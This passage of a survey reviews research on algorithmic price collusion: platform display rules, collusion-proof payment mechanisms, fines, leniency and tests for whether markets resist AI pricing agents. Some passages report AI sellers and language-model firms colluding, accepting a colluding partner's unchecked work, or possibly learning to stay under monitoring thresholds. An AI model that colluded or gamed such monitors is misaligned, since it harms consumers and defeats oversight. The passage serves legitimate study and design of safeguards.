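|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete | 1.47 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sellers fully collude | 1.92 | 0.33 | 1.80 | 0.29 |

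A cartel with fewer products on display charges a little less because its products take fewer sales from one another, but the price cut is never big enough to make up for the missing products. The rule also doesn't reliably break the cartel. Even when customers see only one seller, n sellers can keep colluding if they are patient enough, with a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/n, the threshold for identical goods.

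### Letting a price-cutter keep its place

Johnson and colleagues' second rule, dynamic price-directed prominence, rewards a price cut for longer. The platform starts by showing only the cheapest seller. That seller keeps its place in every later round unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin.

Suppose the margin is 0.30 in the two-seller market above, and sellers can't charge less than their cost of 1. A cartel with one product on display earns at most 0.552 per round, so each seller averages 0.276. A seller that leaves the cartel and charges 1.30 can't lose its place, because a rival would have to charge less than 1 to take it. It earns 0.283 in every round, more than its share of the cartel's profit. Either seller could do this, so the cartel's profit is too small to keep both in, however patient they are. Similar reasoning rules out any other price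 above cost, and the sellers compete for the place until the price reaches cost.

The figures below come from the 2020 working paper *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, which simulated two Q-learning sellers with a discount factor of 0.95. The plain rule applied to every customer. The table reports the dynamic rule at its most effective coverage, which was 96 percent of customers for the more distinct products and 99 percent for the more similar ones. The remaining customers saw both sellers.

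| | More distinct products | More similar products |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark price | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Q-learning price without a rule | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Plain rule: change in price | −7% | −8% |
| Plain rule: change in consumer surplus | −7% | +35% |
| Dynamic rule: change in price | −18% | −14% |
| Dynamic rule: change in consumer surplus | +25% | +75% |

The dynamic rule was also more reliable. With distinct products, it helped customers in about two thirds of 10,000 combinations of learning settings, while the plain rule helped in about one in seven. With three sellers, the dynamic rule helped in 97.5 percent of the combinations and the plain rule in none. The published version also concludes that the gains may require rules that depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. Johnson and colleagues say prices were low because such rules stop programs from taking turns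 to serve customers and splitting the profit.

In theory, the dynamic rule works because rivals can't punish a price-cutter by taking its customers. That may not explain the simulation results, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found no real punishment among similar sellers. The rule also keeps a successful price cut profitable for many consecutive rounds, which gives a Q-learner more chances to raise its estimate for a low price. Testing the sellers' best responses with and without the rule could separate the two explanations.

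Two of the rule's failures come from the way the programs learn. When all customers saw only one seller, prices rose sharply. A seller without the place then earned nothing at almost any price, so it learned nothing from trying different prices. Too large a margin had a similar effect, although in theory a larger margin never hurts. When the programs could observe which seller held the place, the best gain with distinct products rose from 25 to 50 percent, and the rule no longer failed when all customers saw only one seller.

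Variety is harder to restore. The supplement to the published paper (2023) gives a condition under which the dynamic rule can show several sellers and still bring prices down to cost. With the demand settings used for distinct products, showing two sellers would meet this condition only in a market of nearly 6,000 sellers. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller market might also work, though the theory doesn't guarantee this. The supplement also addresses the risk that an early winner keeps its place after a more efficient rival arrives. The platform can reopen the place to all sellers at random times, and prices still fall to cost if it does so rarely enough and the margin is large enough.

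A platform that takes a share of sales revenue may not want either rule. In the simulations, both rules lowered revenue per customer, so the platform would gain only if better prices attracted more shoppers. With similar products and two sellers, the number of shoppers had to rise by about 0.3 percent for every 1 percent gain in consumer surplus. With distinct products, it had to rise by about 2 percent under the dynamic rule.

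### Display rules that a platform learns

The right margin or number of sellers depends on costs and on the sellers' software, and a platform may not know either. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, used reinforcement learning to find a rule instead. Their platform sets a price ceiling, which may depend on the prices the sellers have just posted, and hides any seller whose price is above it. The platform commits to a rule before the sellers respond, and training then repeats three steps.

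1. Two Q-learning sellers set prices under the rule for 50,000 rounds. The platform receives no reward during this time.
2. The sellers stop learning. For 30 rounds, the platform's reward is the consumer surplus at the prices they have learned to charge.
3. The platform's program adjusts the rule, and the sellers start exploring again.

The delay in the reward matters because hiding a seller reduces customers' choice immediately, while the benefit comes later, once the sellers have lowered their prices. When the platform instead learned alongside the sellers and received a reward in every round, its rules did no better than dynamic prominence.

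With the delayed reward, the sellers ended up charging the lowest allowed price above cost, and the platform displayed both of them. Consumer surplus was close to its maximum and well above its level under either form of price-directed prominence. The platform needed to see only posted prices, and also giving its training program access to the sellers' Q-tables made little difference.

A fixed ceiling just above cost is enough to produce this result, but it fails if costs rise. When Brero and colleagues raised the unit cost from 1 to 1.38 or 1.67, the learned fixed ceilings left customers with no surplus. Rules that responded to posted prices could cope much better, provided the researchers had replaced the sellers' prices with random ones in 40 percent of reward rounds during training. These rules let sellers with higher costs charge more while still limiting collusion at the original cost.

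*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) included hidden costs in training. Both sellers had a unit cost of either 1.0 or 1.5, and the platform had to use one rule for both cases. The table shows consumer surplus when the researchers tested the finished rules on newly trained sellers.

| Rule | Cost 1.0 | Cost 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling of 1.55 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
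| Simple hand-made rule | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| Learned rules, mean of 25 | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Learned rules, median | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.743 |
| Best rule from a random search | 0.514 | 0.413 | 0.464 |

The hand-made rule shows both sellers if neither charges more than about 1.31. Otherwise it shows only the cheaper one, or both if they tie, and it hides any seller charging more than 1.55. Sellers with low costs therefore have a reason to undercut each other down to 1.31, but not below it. Sellers with high costs can charge 1.55 and stay on display.

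The best learned rules scored 0.755. Gerstgrasser and colleagues examined one of them and found that it differed from the hand-made rule only when the sellers' prices differed, which changed what sellers earned while experimenting. With low costs, sellers reached 1.31 in all 25 tests of this rule and in 20 of 25 tests of the hand-made one. But five of the 25 learned rules scored below 0.58. An operator could reasonably prefer the hand-made rule, which beat the average learned rule and is much easier to explain to sellers, although the researchers had used simulated sellers to choose its limits too.

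All of these rules come from training against Q-learners. Brero and colleagues also tried sellers that restarted their exploration at different times, but that is a small change. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether learned rules work on other kinds of pricing software. A platform can't easily find out by training on its own marketplace, because the 2022 rules took 50 million rounds to learn, or about 5,700 years of hourly pricing. The platform would have to train in simulation, and the rule could fail if real sellers learn differently from the simulated ones.

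### Recommendations and advertising

Platforms influence sellers' prices even when they have no policy on collusion, because their recommendations determine which sellers get customers. In *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, Xu, Lee and Tan (2023) used hotel booking data to estimate how people search and buy. They then simulated three Q-learning sellers on a platform that recommended two of them to each customer.

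| What the recommender maximised | Average price | Customers' utility |
|---|---|---|
| Platform revenue | 2.38 | 0.37 |
| Nothing (random display) | 1.66 | 0.48 |
| Customers' utility | 0.91 | 0.65 |

A recommender that maximises revenue has the opposite effect to price-directed prominence. A seller that raises its price may lose some buyers, but the platform shows it to more people. Once all three sellers charge a high price, one that changes its price brings in less revenue, so the platform shows it less and it has a reason to go back. The recommender thus punishes deviation even if the sellers' programs don't.

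Xu and colleagues also varied how many sellers the utility-maximising recommender showed. Customers' utility was 0.55 with one seller, 0.65 with two and 0.61 with three, while the average price rose from 0.69 to 0.91 to 1.31. Showing all three sellers gave customers the most choice but left the platform with less influence over prices.

The two sets of simulations give conflicting results on when hiding sellers helps. Xu and colleagues found that showing more sellers helped customers when products were similar and could hurt them when products were distinct. But Johnson and colleagues found that the plain rule, which hides sellers, worked better for similar products. The two groups model search differently, and Xu and colleagues' platform picks products by customers' expected utility rather than by price alone. A platform should therefore test how many sellers to display for the products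 it lists.

Coordination can even benefit customers when it lowers sellers' costs. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) gave two Q-learning sellers control of their prices and their bids for one sponsored position. Coordination could raise the sellers' profits through higher prices or lower bids. When searching takes a lot of effort, many customers look only at the top of the page, so competing sellers bid a lot for the sponsored position and pass the expense on to customers in their prices. In that setting, the programs learned to bid less, and their prices fell below the competitive level. Sellers' profits rose, and the platform's extra commission on sales could outweigh its lost advertising revenue.

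Zhao and Berman found that raising the reserve price in the advertising auction didn't help the platform, because it pushed the programs further towards low bids. Raising the commission helped the platform, and sellers and customers still benefited. An operator that responded to low bids by restoring competition only in the advertising auction could therefore inadvertently raise prices for shoppers.

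The model uses a first-price auction, whereas Amazon uses a generalised second-price one. Zhao and Berman don't expect this difference to matter much, but Banchio and Skrzypacz found that the format could determine whether Q-learners bid low. In data from more than 2,000 search terms on Amazon, prices were lower where high search costs coincided with heavy use of algorithms, as predicted. However, the researchers inferred the use of algorithms from patterns in prices, so the data can't establish that low advertising bids caused the lower prices.

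### Payments that leave a ring nothing to gain

A *collusion-proof* mechanism removes the profit from joining a cartel, whereas display rules make it attractive to leave one. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (2015) defines it as a mechanism in which no group can raise its members' total utility by misreporting together. Using the total accounts for side payments, which a ring can use to compensate a member that loses out. According to *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025), mechanisms this strict are notoriously hard to design, so researchers often settle for weaker guarantees, such as protection against groups up to a certain size.

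In the 1990s, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort modeled a colluding group as having to design its own side agreement, even though its members can't check one another's private information. The seller can then look for rules under which no side agreement is better for the group than honest play. Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim later showed how to make many mechanisms robust to collusion by holding constant the total amount the group can gain at the seller's expense.

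A small example shows the idea. Two bidders each value an object at either 10 or 20, with equal probability. In an honest second-price auction, the seller receives 20 if both values are 20 and 10 otherwise, or 12.50 on average. If the bidders collude and one bids zero, the seller gets nothing. The seller could instead ask both for their values, give the object to the one with the higher report, and use these payments:

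| Reports | Who gets the object | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Both 20 | Chosen at random | 6.25 each |
| 20 and 10 | Bidder who reported 20 | That bidder pays 13.75, and the other receives 1.25 |
| Both 10 | Chosen at random | 6.25 each |

The payments always add up to 12.50, so the two bidders can't lower their total by lying together. A lie can only give the object to the bidder who values it less. A bidder acting alone also does best by telling the truth. For example, a bidder with a value of 20 whose rival reports 10 gains 6.25 by reporting 20. If she reports 10 as well, she gets the object half the time and gains 3.75 on average.

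*Maximizing revenue in the presence of intermediaries* (2021) identifies two limits of Che and Kim's mechanisms, and the example has both. The payments depend on details of the bidders' values, so a seller that misjudged the odds would choose the wrong total. Bidders can also end up losing money. If both values are 10, each bidder pays 6.25 for a 50% chance of an object worth 10 and loses 1.25 on average. A ring could still gain by staying away in such cases, so the seller needs the bidders to commit before they compare values.

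Spontaneous coupling keeps returning learning programs to an outcome that both prefer to the competitive one. The fixed total rules out such an outcome, because honest reports already give the pair the highest total it can get. This advantage, which the theory wasn't designed to provide, should make low revenue less of a danger as long as the programs take part. But programs that are free to stay out may learn to do so, because a bidder with a value of 10 only breaks even on average against an honest rival, and loses money if the rival often reports 10 while exploring.

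### Guaranteeing each participant a minimum

More recent mechanisms protect participants from one another when their circumstances change over time. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) builds on Csóka's earlier work with Liu, Rodivilov and Teytelboym. Each player has a strategy that secures a certain level of expected utility even if all the others coordinate against them.

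In Csóka's example, three players share one object. Player 1's value is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 14, player 2's is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 11, and player 3's is always 8. First they report these ranges, and then each learns and reports an actual value. The player with the highest report gets the object, and the players make payments to one another that add up to zero.

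If player 3 gets the object, it pays 6 and gains 2. If someone else gets it, player 3 receives 2. Player 3 also receives a fixed payment of at least 2/3, so it gains at least 2.67 whatever the other two report. Players 1 and 2 are guaranteed at least 3.67 and 3.17, respectively, on average over their own possible values, whatever the others report.

These guarantees leave little to gain from collusion. Giving the object to whoever values it most creates an average total value of 9.94. Since player 3 always gets at least 2.67, the other two can get at most 7.27 between them, however they coordinate. Their guarantees add up to 6.83, so collusion can bring them at most 0.44 more. The mechanism protects the players and the value they create, but it doesn't raise revenue for a seller, because all the payments stay among the players.

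Programs that share computing time or access to a tool may have no money to exchange. For repeated allocation, Csóka replaces payments with budgets of virtual credit, and a player that overspends loses access for all remaining rounds. The price is a weaker guarantee, especially over short periods. Player 3's falls from 2.67T over T rounds to

2.67T − 5.86 √T ln T.

This is worthless for the first hundred rounds, about half the full amount after 1,000 rounds, and about 97 percent after a million. The mechanism is therefore better suited to software that interacts very often than to people who meet a few times a year.

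Buyers who hold tenders also need rules that protect them from collusion. Csóka's *Efficient Teamwork* (2006), an early paper on this, found that a second-price tender was efficient but vulnerable to collusion, while a first-price tender resisted collusion and was reasonably efficient. Ordinary auctions have a similar trade-off. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) continues this work for projects whose costs and progress are uncertain.

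### Assumptions that learning agents break

A guarantee of this kind holds for a particular strategy, so a player benefits only if it finds that strategy or does at least as well by other means. Csóka argues that a rational player would never accept less than it could secure by reporting truthfully, but doesn't predict that players will do so. Q-learners might accept less, since those in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's audit often missed a more profitable plan. The argument fits no-regret learners better. If the same allocation repeats independently, with payments, a no-regret learner that compares its results with those of truthful reporting will earn at least the guaranteed amount in the long run.

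Exploration causes a separate problem in the version without money. The budgets allow for bad luck, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, but a program that keeps sending random reports at a constant rate can overspend in proportion to the number of rounds. It would eventually exhaust its budget and lose access for good. An operator could let new programs practise in a simulation first, or require them to stop exploring before they join.

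Laffont and Martimort's approach also relies on ring members not knowing each other's private information. That assumption is doubtful for copies of one language model with similar prompts, since each may be able to guess what the others know. Payments that add up to a fixed total are safer here, because a ring can't reduce its members' combined payment even if it knows all their private information.

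Finally, the theory of dynamic prominence assumes that sellers reason backwards from the future value of holding the display place. A Q-learner has to discover that value by experiment, which is why the rule failed when it left the losing seller with no customers to learn from. A language-model agent could read the rule in its prompt and work out the consequences without experimenting. It could also notice that a rival who has just won the place will be hard to remove, and propose taking turns before either cuts its price.

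## Penalties, leniency and enforced rules

Competition authorities fine cartels to make collusion unprofitable. Idowu and colleagues give two European examples. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros for a long-running price cartel. In 2025 it fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo 329 million euros for dividing up markets, exchanging sensitive information and agreeing not to poach each other's staff. Managers at other firms can read about these cases and change their behavior, but a Q-learning program responds only to the payoffs it receives.

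### Fines and confessions

A fine deters a firm from colluding if the expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it) exceeds the gain from colluding. Suppose two firms would each gain 10 from colluding, and the authority has a 15 percent chance of catching them. The fine on each firm must then be more than 10/0.15, or about 67. With a fine of 40, the expected fine is only 6, so colluding is still profitable.

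Leniency programs offer immunity or a reduced fine to the first cartel member that confesses. The truck maker MAN revealed its cartel and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. Leniency gives members another reason to cheat, since a firm can undercut the others and then report them to avoid the fine. It also gives each member a reason to fear the others. If a firm thinks its partner will report with probability r, its chance of paying the fine rises from 0.15 to r + 0.15(1 − r). With a fine of 40, colluding stops being profitable once that chance reaches 0.25, which happens when r is about 0.12.

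In one laboratory experiment, groups that discussed prices had a 15 percent chance of detection in each period, and each member of a detected group paid 10 percent of its turnover, so the expected fine was just 1.5 percent of turnover. When members could also report their cartel in exchange for a lower fine, 47 percent fewer cartels formed for a given number of people who wanted to collude, and prices were lower. People who refused to join also held out more persistently, which blocked cartels in their groups.

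In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2014) found that leniency combined with a high fine strongly deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of detecting them by itself. They attribute most of the effect to distrust between partners. Their related experiment, *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, found that leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Prices fell only when whistleblowers also received rewards.

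Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *From overt to tacit collusion*, point out that most of these experiments give participants no way to avoid competition except illegal talks. When participants had other ways, leniency could push them from overt collusion into tacit collusion, where there is nothing to confess. Learning programs that collude without communicating also have nothing to confess.

### What a fine does to a learner

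A fine that a firm pays from its legal budget doesn't change its pricing program's estimates. The fine changes the program's prices only if someone deducts it, at the right time, from the payoffs the program learns from.

In the earlier High–Low example, a seller's estimates were 50 for the high price and 30 for the low one. It tried the low price once, earned 8, and raised that estimate to 32.3. Suppose a fine of 100 for its past high prices arrives in the same round. The new estimate for the low price is

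0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (8 − 100 + 0.9 × 50) = 22.3.

The program has learned that cutting its price is expensive. If the fine had arrived while it was charging the high price, its estimate for the high price would have dropped from 50 to 40, still too high to change its choice. Deducting 3, the gain from colluding, in every round at the high price would work better. The deduction would always affect the estimate for the high price and would bring it below 30 after about 110 rounds.

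Idowu and colleagues suggest that a penalty could also cover the recent actions that led to a collusive outcome. This requires a training method that gives earlier actions credit or blame for later results. Tran and Yu trained language models against a price-copying rival, and the models learned to keep prices high only if training counted later profits. When training counted only the current round, the models undercut the rival until prices were near the benchmark. Models trained this way would not learn to connect a price with a fine imposed even one round later.

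A penalty can also come too late in training. *Learning to Charge More* shows that Q-learning firms' prices can lock in once the firms stop experimenting. If the owner has also stopped the pricing program from updating its estimates, a fine won't change its prices until someone retrains it.

The authority also needs a trigger it can measure, but the competitive price depends on costs and demand, which outsiders rarely know. Even when collusion is evident, it may be hard to tell which agent caused it. Idowu and colleagues add that an owner can copy or slightly alter a sanctioned agent and relaunch it with a clean record.

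### A penalty for charging more than average

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, tested a penalty that doesn't require knowing the competitive price. They simulated two platforms that use Q-learning to set a price for buyers and a price for sellers. They tested the penalty in two markets where users benefited strongly from the presence of other users and where the collusion index was above 0.7 without a penalty.

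The researchers then reduced a platform's reward whenever one of its prices was above the two platforms' average, deducting the excess multiplied by a coefficient ρ. The index fell to about 0.3 when ρ was 0.2 in one market and 0.3 in the other. That is roughly the level the programs reach when users don't affect one another, so a penalty of this size removed the extra collusion that came from network effects but left the rest. Higher coefficients could push the index below zero.

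The penalty isn't really a fine for colluding, because two platforms that charge the same high price are both at the average and pay nothing. It makes a high price less attractive whenever the rival experiments with a lower one. It also discourages a platform from raising a price that is too low, which may be why a large penalty can push profits below the benchmark. In a real market, a platform with higher costs or a better service could have to pay the penalty without colluding.

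Chica and colleagues say the method can work only if regulators enforce it. Researchers have since tested penalties on language-model sellers, and penalties that target retaliation instead of high prices.

### Three remedies for language-model sellers

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a warning, a financial penalty and a new competitor as remedies for collusion. It used the two-seller market and the two prompts from Fish and colleagues, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model. Each combination of prompt and remedy had seven runs of 300 rounds.

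- The warning told the sellers in their prompt that the market was monitored.
- The penalty, called expected damages, kept a running total of how much each seller had overcharged. In each round, it multiplied this total by a detection probability that rose with the average market price, and deducted the result from the seller's profit. The sellers saw their reduced profits but weren't told about the penalty.
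- The new competitor set a random price around 1.47, the two-seller benchmark, in every round.

The table shows average prices over the last 50 rounds. The index is based on prices, and the random entrant has its own benchmark of about 1.38.

| Remedy | Price, profit prompt | Index | Runs above benchmark | Price, undercutting prompt | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 | −0.17 |
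| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 | −0.09 |
| Random entrant | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 | −0.57 |

Garra based the penalty on a 2005 model by Joseph Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine doesn't change it. The penalty met all the requirements for reaching a learner because it showed up in the profits the sellers read, it arrived every round, and a formula triggered it. Garra found no clear sign in the sellers' notes that they had noticed a regulator, so they were probably reacting to lower profits rather than a threat. However, the formula relied on the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

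The random entrant lowered prices the most, but it also took customers from the other two sellers, so ordinary competition explains part of the effect. Prices below the benchmark aren't necessarily a success, because the sellers were earning less than they could have.

The ranking of the remedies is tentative because each condition had only seven runs. Garra's significance tests compare the two prompts under each remedy, not the remedies with one another. The gap between the prompts was no longer significant under any of the remedies, but with so few runs, a gap that shrank without disappearing could easily miss significance.

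### A written ban and an enforced one

A larger experiment supports the idea that consequences matter more than wording. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated two firms that each decided how much of two products to make. Language-model agents in this kind of market tend to divide the products so that each firm specialises in one. The researchers paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible combinations and ran each pairing 15 times under each of three regimes, for 90 runs per regime.

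The firms had no rules in one regime. In another, their prompts contained a fixed text forbidding collusion and market division. The third used a *governance graph*, a public document that lists the standings a firm can have, the evidence that moves it from one to another, and the consequences. A firm began as active and could be warned, fined or suspended. Each fine was 35, 75 or 100 percent of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of 200 dollars, and a suspended firm could sell nothing for several rounds.

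A simple program watched the firms' output for signs of collusion, such as simultaneous changes or one firm dominating a product. Another program applied the sanctions. Every round, both firms received a notice of their standing and advice on how to recover it.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the competitive benchmark.

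| Regime | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion | Firms' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44% | 76,711 |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 6% | 66,815 |

The governance graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban had no consistent effect, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). The ban in Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiment worked much better, but it was worded differently and applied to a different market.

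The researchers use the same condition for deterrence as for people, which is that the probability of a sanction times its cost must be at least the gain from colluding. But their firms weren't deterred in advance, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The first sanction took effect around round 5 on average, early enough for the firms to see both their actions and the result in the 30 rounds of history they read.

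The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices also gave the firms repeated advice, which the fixed ban did not. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would separate their effects. The grades measure much the same things as the program that triggered the sanctions, so firms could have learned to avoid its thresholds without competing fully. One condition for relief was a concentration index of 0.65 or less, which two firms can meet even if one sells 77 percent of a product. Lower profits suggest that competition increased, although the fines may account for part of the drop.

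### Penalising retaliation

A regulator could also try to remove the threat that is supposed to keep prices high. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) does this with a method called CURB, which changes the sellers' learning rule but not the market.

CURB reduces a seller's reward more the more its prices depend on whether its rival has just cut its price. A rival's price counts as a cut if it is below the median of that rival's recent prices. CURB measures the dependence by the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probability of each price after a cut and its probability otherwise. For example, if a seller charges a high price 90 percent of the time after its rival kept its price up and 20 percent of the time after a cut, and otherwise charges a low price, the distance is 0.7.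 CURB multiplies this distance by a penalty strength λ. At λ = 0.2, the seller loses 0.14 per round, a large share of the roughly 0.32 that colluding sellers earn.

Two sellers could avoid this penalty by charging the monopoly price whatever happens. CURB therefore also trains each seller on invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't respond.

In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, the collusion index fell from 0.88 to 0.003 at λ = 0.2. The penalty alone removed only part of the collusion, and the invented experiences alone barely reduced it. With three sellers, the index came close to zero only at λ = 0.5. The method also worked when firms chose quantities instead of prices, and it substantially reduced collusion between sellers that used neural networks.

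Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a strong enough penalty rules out any stable arrangement between two sellers that depends on punishment. The proof requires λ to exceed the difference between the highest and lowest profit a seller can make in a round. In the pricing market, that difference is about 0.33 in the usual units, so the proof doesn't cover the success at λ = 0.2.

The proof also tells us little about collusion that doesn't depend on punishment, and the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found no punishment mechanism in similar Q-learning sellers. CURB may instead have worked because sellers stopped reacting to their rival's last price. Such sellers behave much like sellers without memory, which Calvano and colleagues found earned only a little more than the benchmark. Running the audit's tests on sellers before and after CURB would help show why it worked.

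The penalty could also discourage normal competition. When costs change, a competitive seller may have good reason to follow its rival's price down, and CURB would treat this as retaliation. The invented experiences also need realistic profits, which Sivachandran and Paleja calculated from the market's exact demand formula. A real firm would have to estimate demand.

A firm has little reason to adopt CURB voluntarily. If both firms use it, each one's profit falls by about 31 percent, from 0.32 to 0.22 per round. The experiments also don't show what happens to a firm that adopts it when its rival doesn't. A regulator or marketplace would have to require the method and inspect each firm's training code to check that it was in use, which is much more demanding than publishing a rule about prices.

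### Leniency without an agreement

Leniency depends on cartel members knowing they are colluding, having evidence to offer and fearing that another member will report first. Q-learners that have drifted to high prices meet none of these conditions. They can only set prices, so they cannot report anyone, and they have no secret agreement to reveal. Their owners could hand over the software, but it would contain no promise to a rival.

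An operator could add a "report" action and attach a reward to it, but a Q-learner would only learn whether reporting increases its total reward. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might file false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Leniency appears to be untested on learners that never made any agreement.

An operator can copy leniency's effect on the payoff from cheating. Idowu and colleagues describe Banerjee's proposal that the operator guarantee the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, paying only if the others retaliate. In theory, the sellers would all rush to cut first and the operator would never have to pay.

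*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) tests a similar idea. The operator collects committed orders from buyers and offers them to sellers willing to charge a low enough price. A seller that undercuts its rivals therefore keeps some customers even if the others cut their prices afterwards. The rule doesn't require anyone to confess or prove that an agreement existed. When the researchers retrained neural-network sellers under it, the average price fell from 1.65 to 1.56, closing about 47 percent of the gap to the competitive price.

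Agents that collude knowingly are better candidates for leniency. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes a scheme for groups of robots in which each robot pays a deposit to guarantee its honesty. A robot can report a colluding group by naming its members and describing what they did. If the system manager verifies the report, the robot receives the deposits of those it named, but if the report is invalid, it loses a deposit of its own.

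Language-model agents may also be willing to give evidence. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents with a history of colluding accepted a partner's work in 50 of 60 cases without receiving the log they needed to check it, compared with 5 of 60 for agents without that history. When an auditor asked whether the log had arrived, none of them covered for its partner. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't test leniency, because the agents weren't choosing between immunity and a fine.

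### The legal position

Authorities can fine a firm only if it has broken a rule, and firms whose independent programs keep prices high may not have broken one. Tran and Yu note that competition law targets agreements between people and may not cover tacit collusion between AI agents. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) describes a model in which two short-sighted firms choose their pricing software independently, yet repeatedly raise prices to collusive levels. The paper concludes that such price rises alone aren't evidence of collusion and that more is needed, such as inside information about the software.

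Lawsuits and proposed laws have focused on shared software and shared data. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, alleging that its software had helped landlords coordinate rent increases. Sivachandran and Paleja stress that no landlord had explicitly agreed to fix prices. A bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2024 would ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data or were trained on it. Chica and colleagues point out that such a ban would not cover their programs, which learned to collude from public prices alone.

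*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeats a suggestion that authorities should focus less on individual cartels and more on tools that make collusion easier, including pricing algorithms, even where there is no conspiracy. It describes a blanket ban on such algorithms as unlikely. A private marketplace has more freedom than a competition authority, because it can write a measurable pricing rule into its contracts and charge a fee for breaking it, without proving an agreement.

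## Testing whether an environment resists collusion

An operator that adopts any of these design features needs to know whether it works on the programs that will take part. The operator cannot identify collusion from prices or revenue alone, because both also depend on participants' costs and on what they are trying to maximise.

### Low revenue without collusion

Some advertising exchanges reported losing significant revenue after moving from second-price to first-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations suggest that bidding programs might have been colluding. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, offer another explanation. Advertisers usually give a specialist firm a fixed budget to bid with and don't want any of it back. They therefore judge the firm by its return on investment, (v − p)/p, where v is the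 value of an advertising slot and p the price paid, instead of by the profit v − p.

Suppose three bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and one of them expects the other two to bid half their values. A bid of b, up to 0.5, then wins with probability (2b)², and the expected return is

(2b)² × (v − b)/b = 4b(v − b),

which is highest at b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is therefore an equilibrium. Bidders who maximised profit would bid two thirds. The highest of the three values averages 0.75, so a first-price auction brings in 0.375 from the first group and 0.50 from the second. In a second-price auction both groups bid their full values and the seller receives 0.50. Switching to first-price auctions would cost this seller a quarter of its revenue although nobody colludes. With ten bidders the loss is only about 1 percent.

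Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner also reproduced the low bids that Banchio and Skrzypacz had found among identical Q-learners. They saw no collusion when they mixed Q-learners with other common algorithms, and even among Q-learners it wasn't robust when their settings differed. The published version of *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* is more cautious. It doesn't rule out collusion in real advertising markets, because its simulated market is stable while real budgets and competitors change. It does show that a fall in revenue after such a switch isn't enough to diagnose collusion.

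### Benchmarks, forced deviations and new partners

The simplest test compares the outcome with a computed benchmark. Computing it requires knowing the participants' costs or values, the demand they face and their objectives, which an operator knows in a simulation but rarely in a live market. The comparison is misleading if the benchmark assumes the wrong objective, as in the advertising example, or the wrong number of sellers. Even with a correct benchmark, the comparison doesn't show why prices are high.

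A forced deviation can help identify the cause, but the operator must be able to intervene in the market and, preferably, copy it. Tran and Yu add several checks worth using.

- They copied markets without forcing a deviation, to see how far two copies drift apart by chance. Agents gave the same answers in 94 to 98 percent of calls when the researchers ran the models themselves, but in only 23 to 45 percent through OpenAI's service. A test that relies on such a service needs more runs.
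- They tested agents that could not be colluding, such as sellers that took only the current round into account.
- They multiplied all the money amounts by ten. Every equilibrium, collusive or not, keeps its index when this happens, so a change in the index points to a rule of thumb. The index moved in six of seven set-ups with prompted open models.
- They told some sellers to punish price cuts. These sellers answered with cuts 1.72 times as large, which confirmed that the test could detect punishment.

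A test that forces a price cut for only one round will miss sellers that punish only large or repeated cuts. It can also make an arrangement look more stable than it is. In the audit of Q-learning sellers, the arrangement proved less stable when sellers could deviate for longer.

Re-matching requires agents from several separate training runs. If prices fall when the agents meet new partners, the original partners had learned an arrangement specific to each other. The operator should then let the new pairs keep learning, because high prices can partly recover, as they did among the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study.

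### Auditing a seller's records

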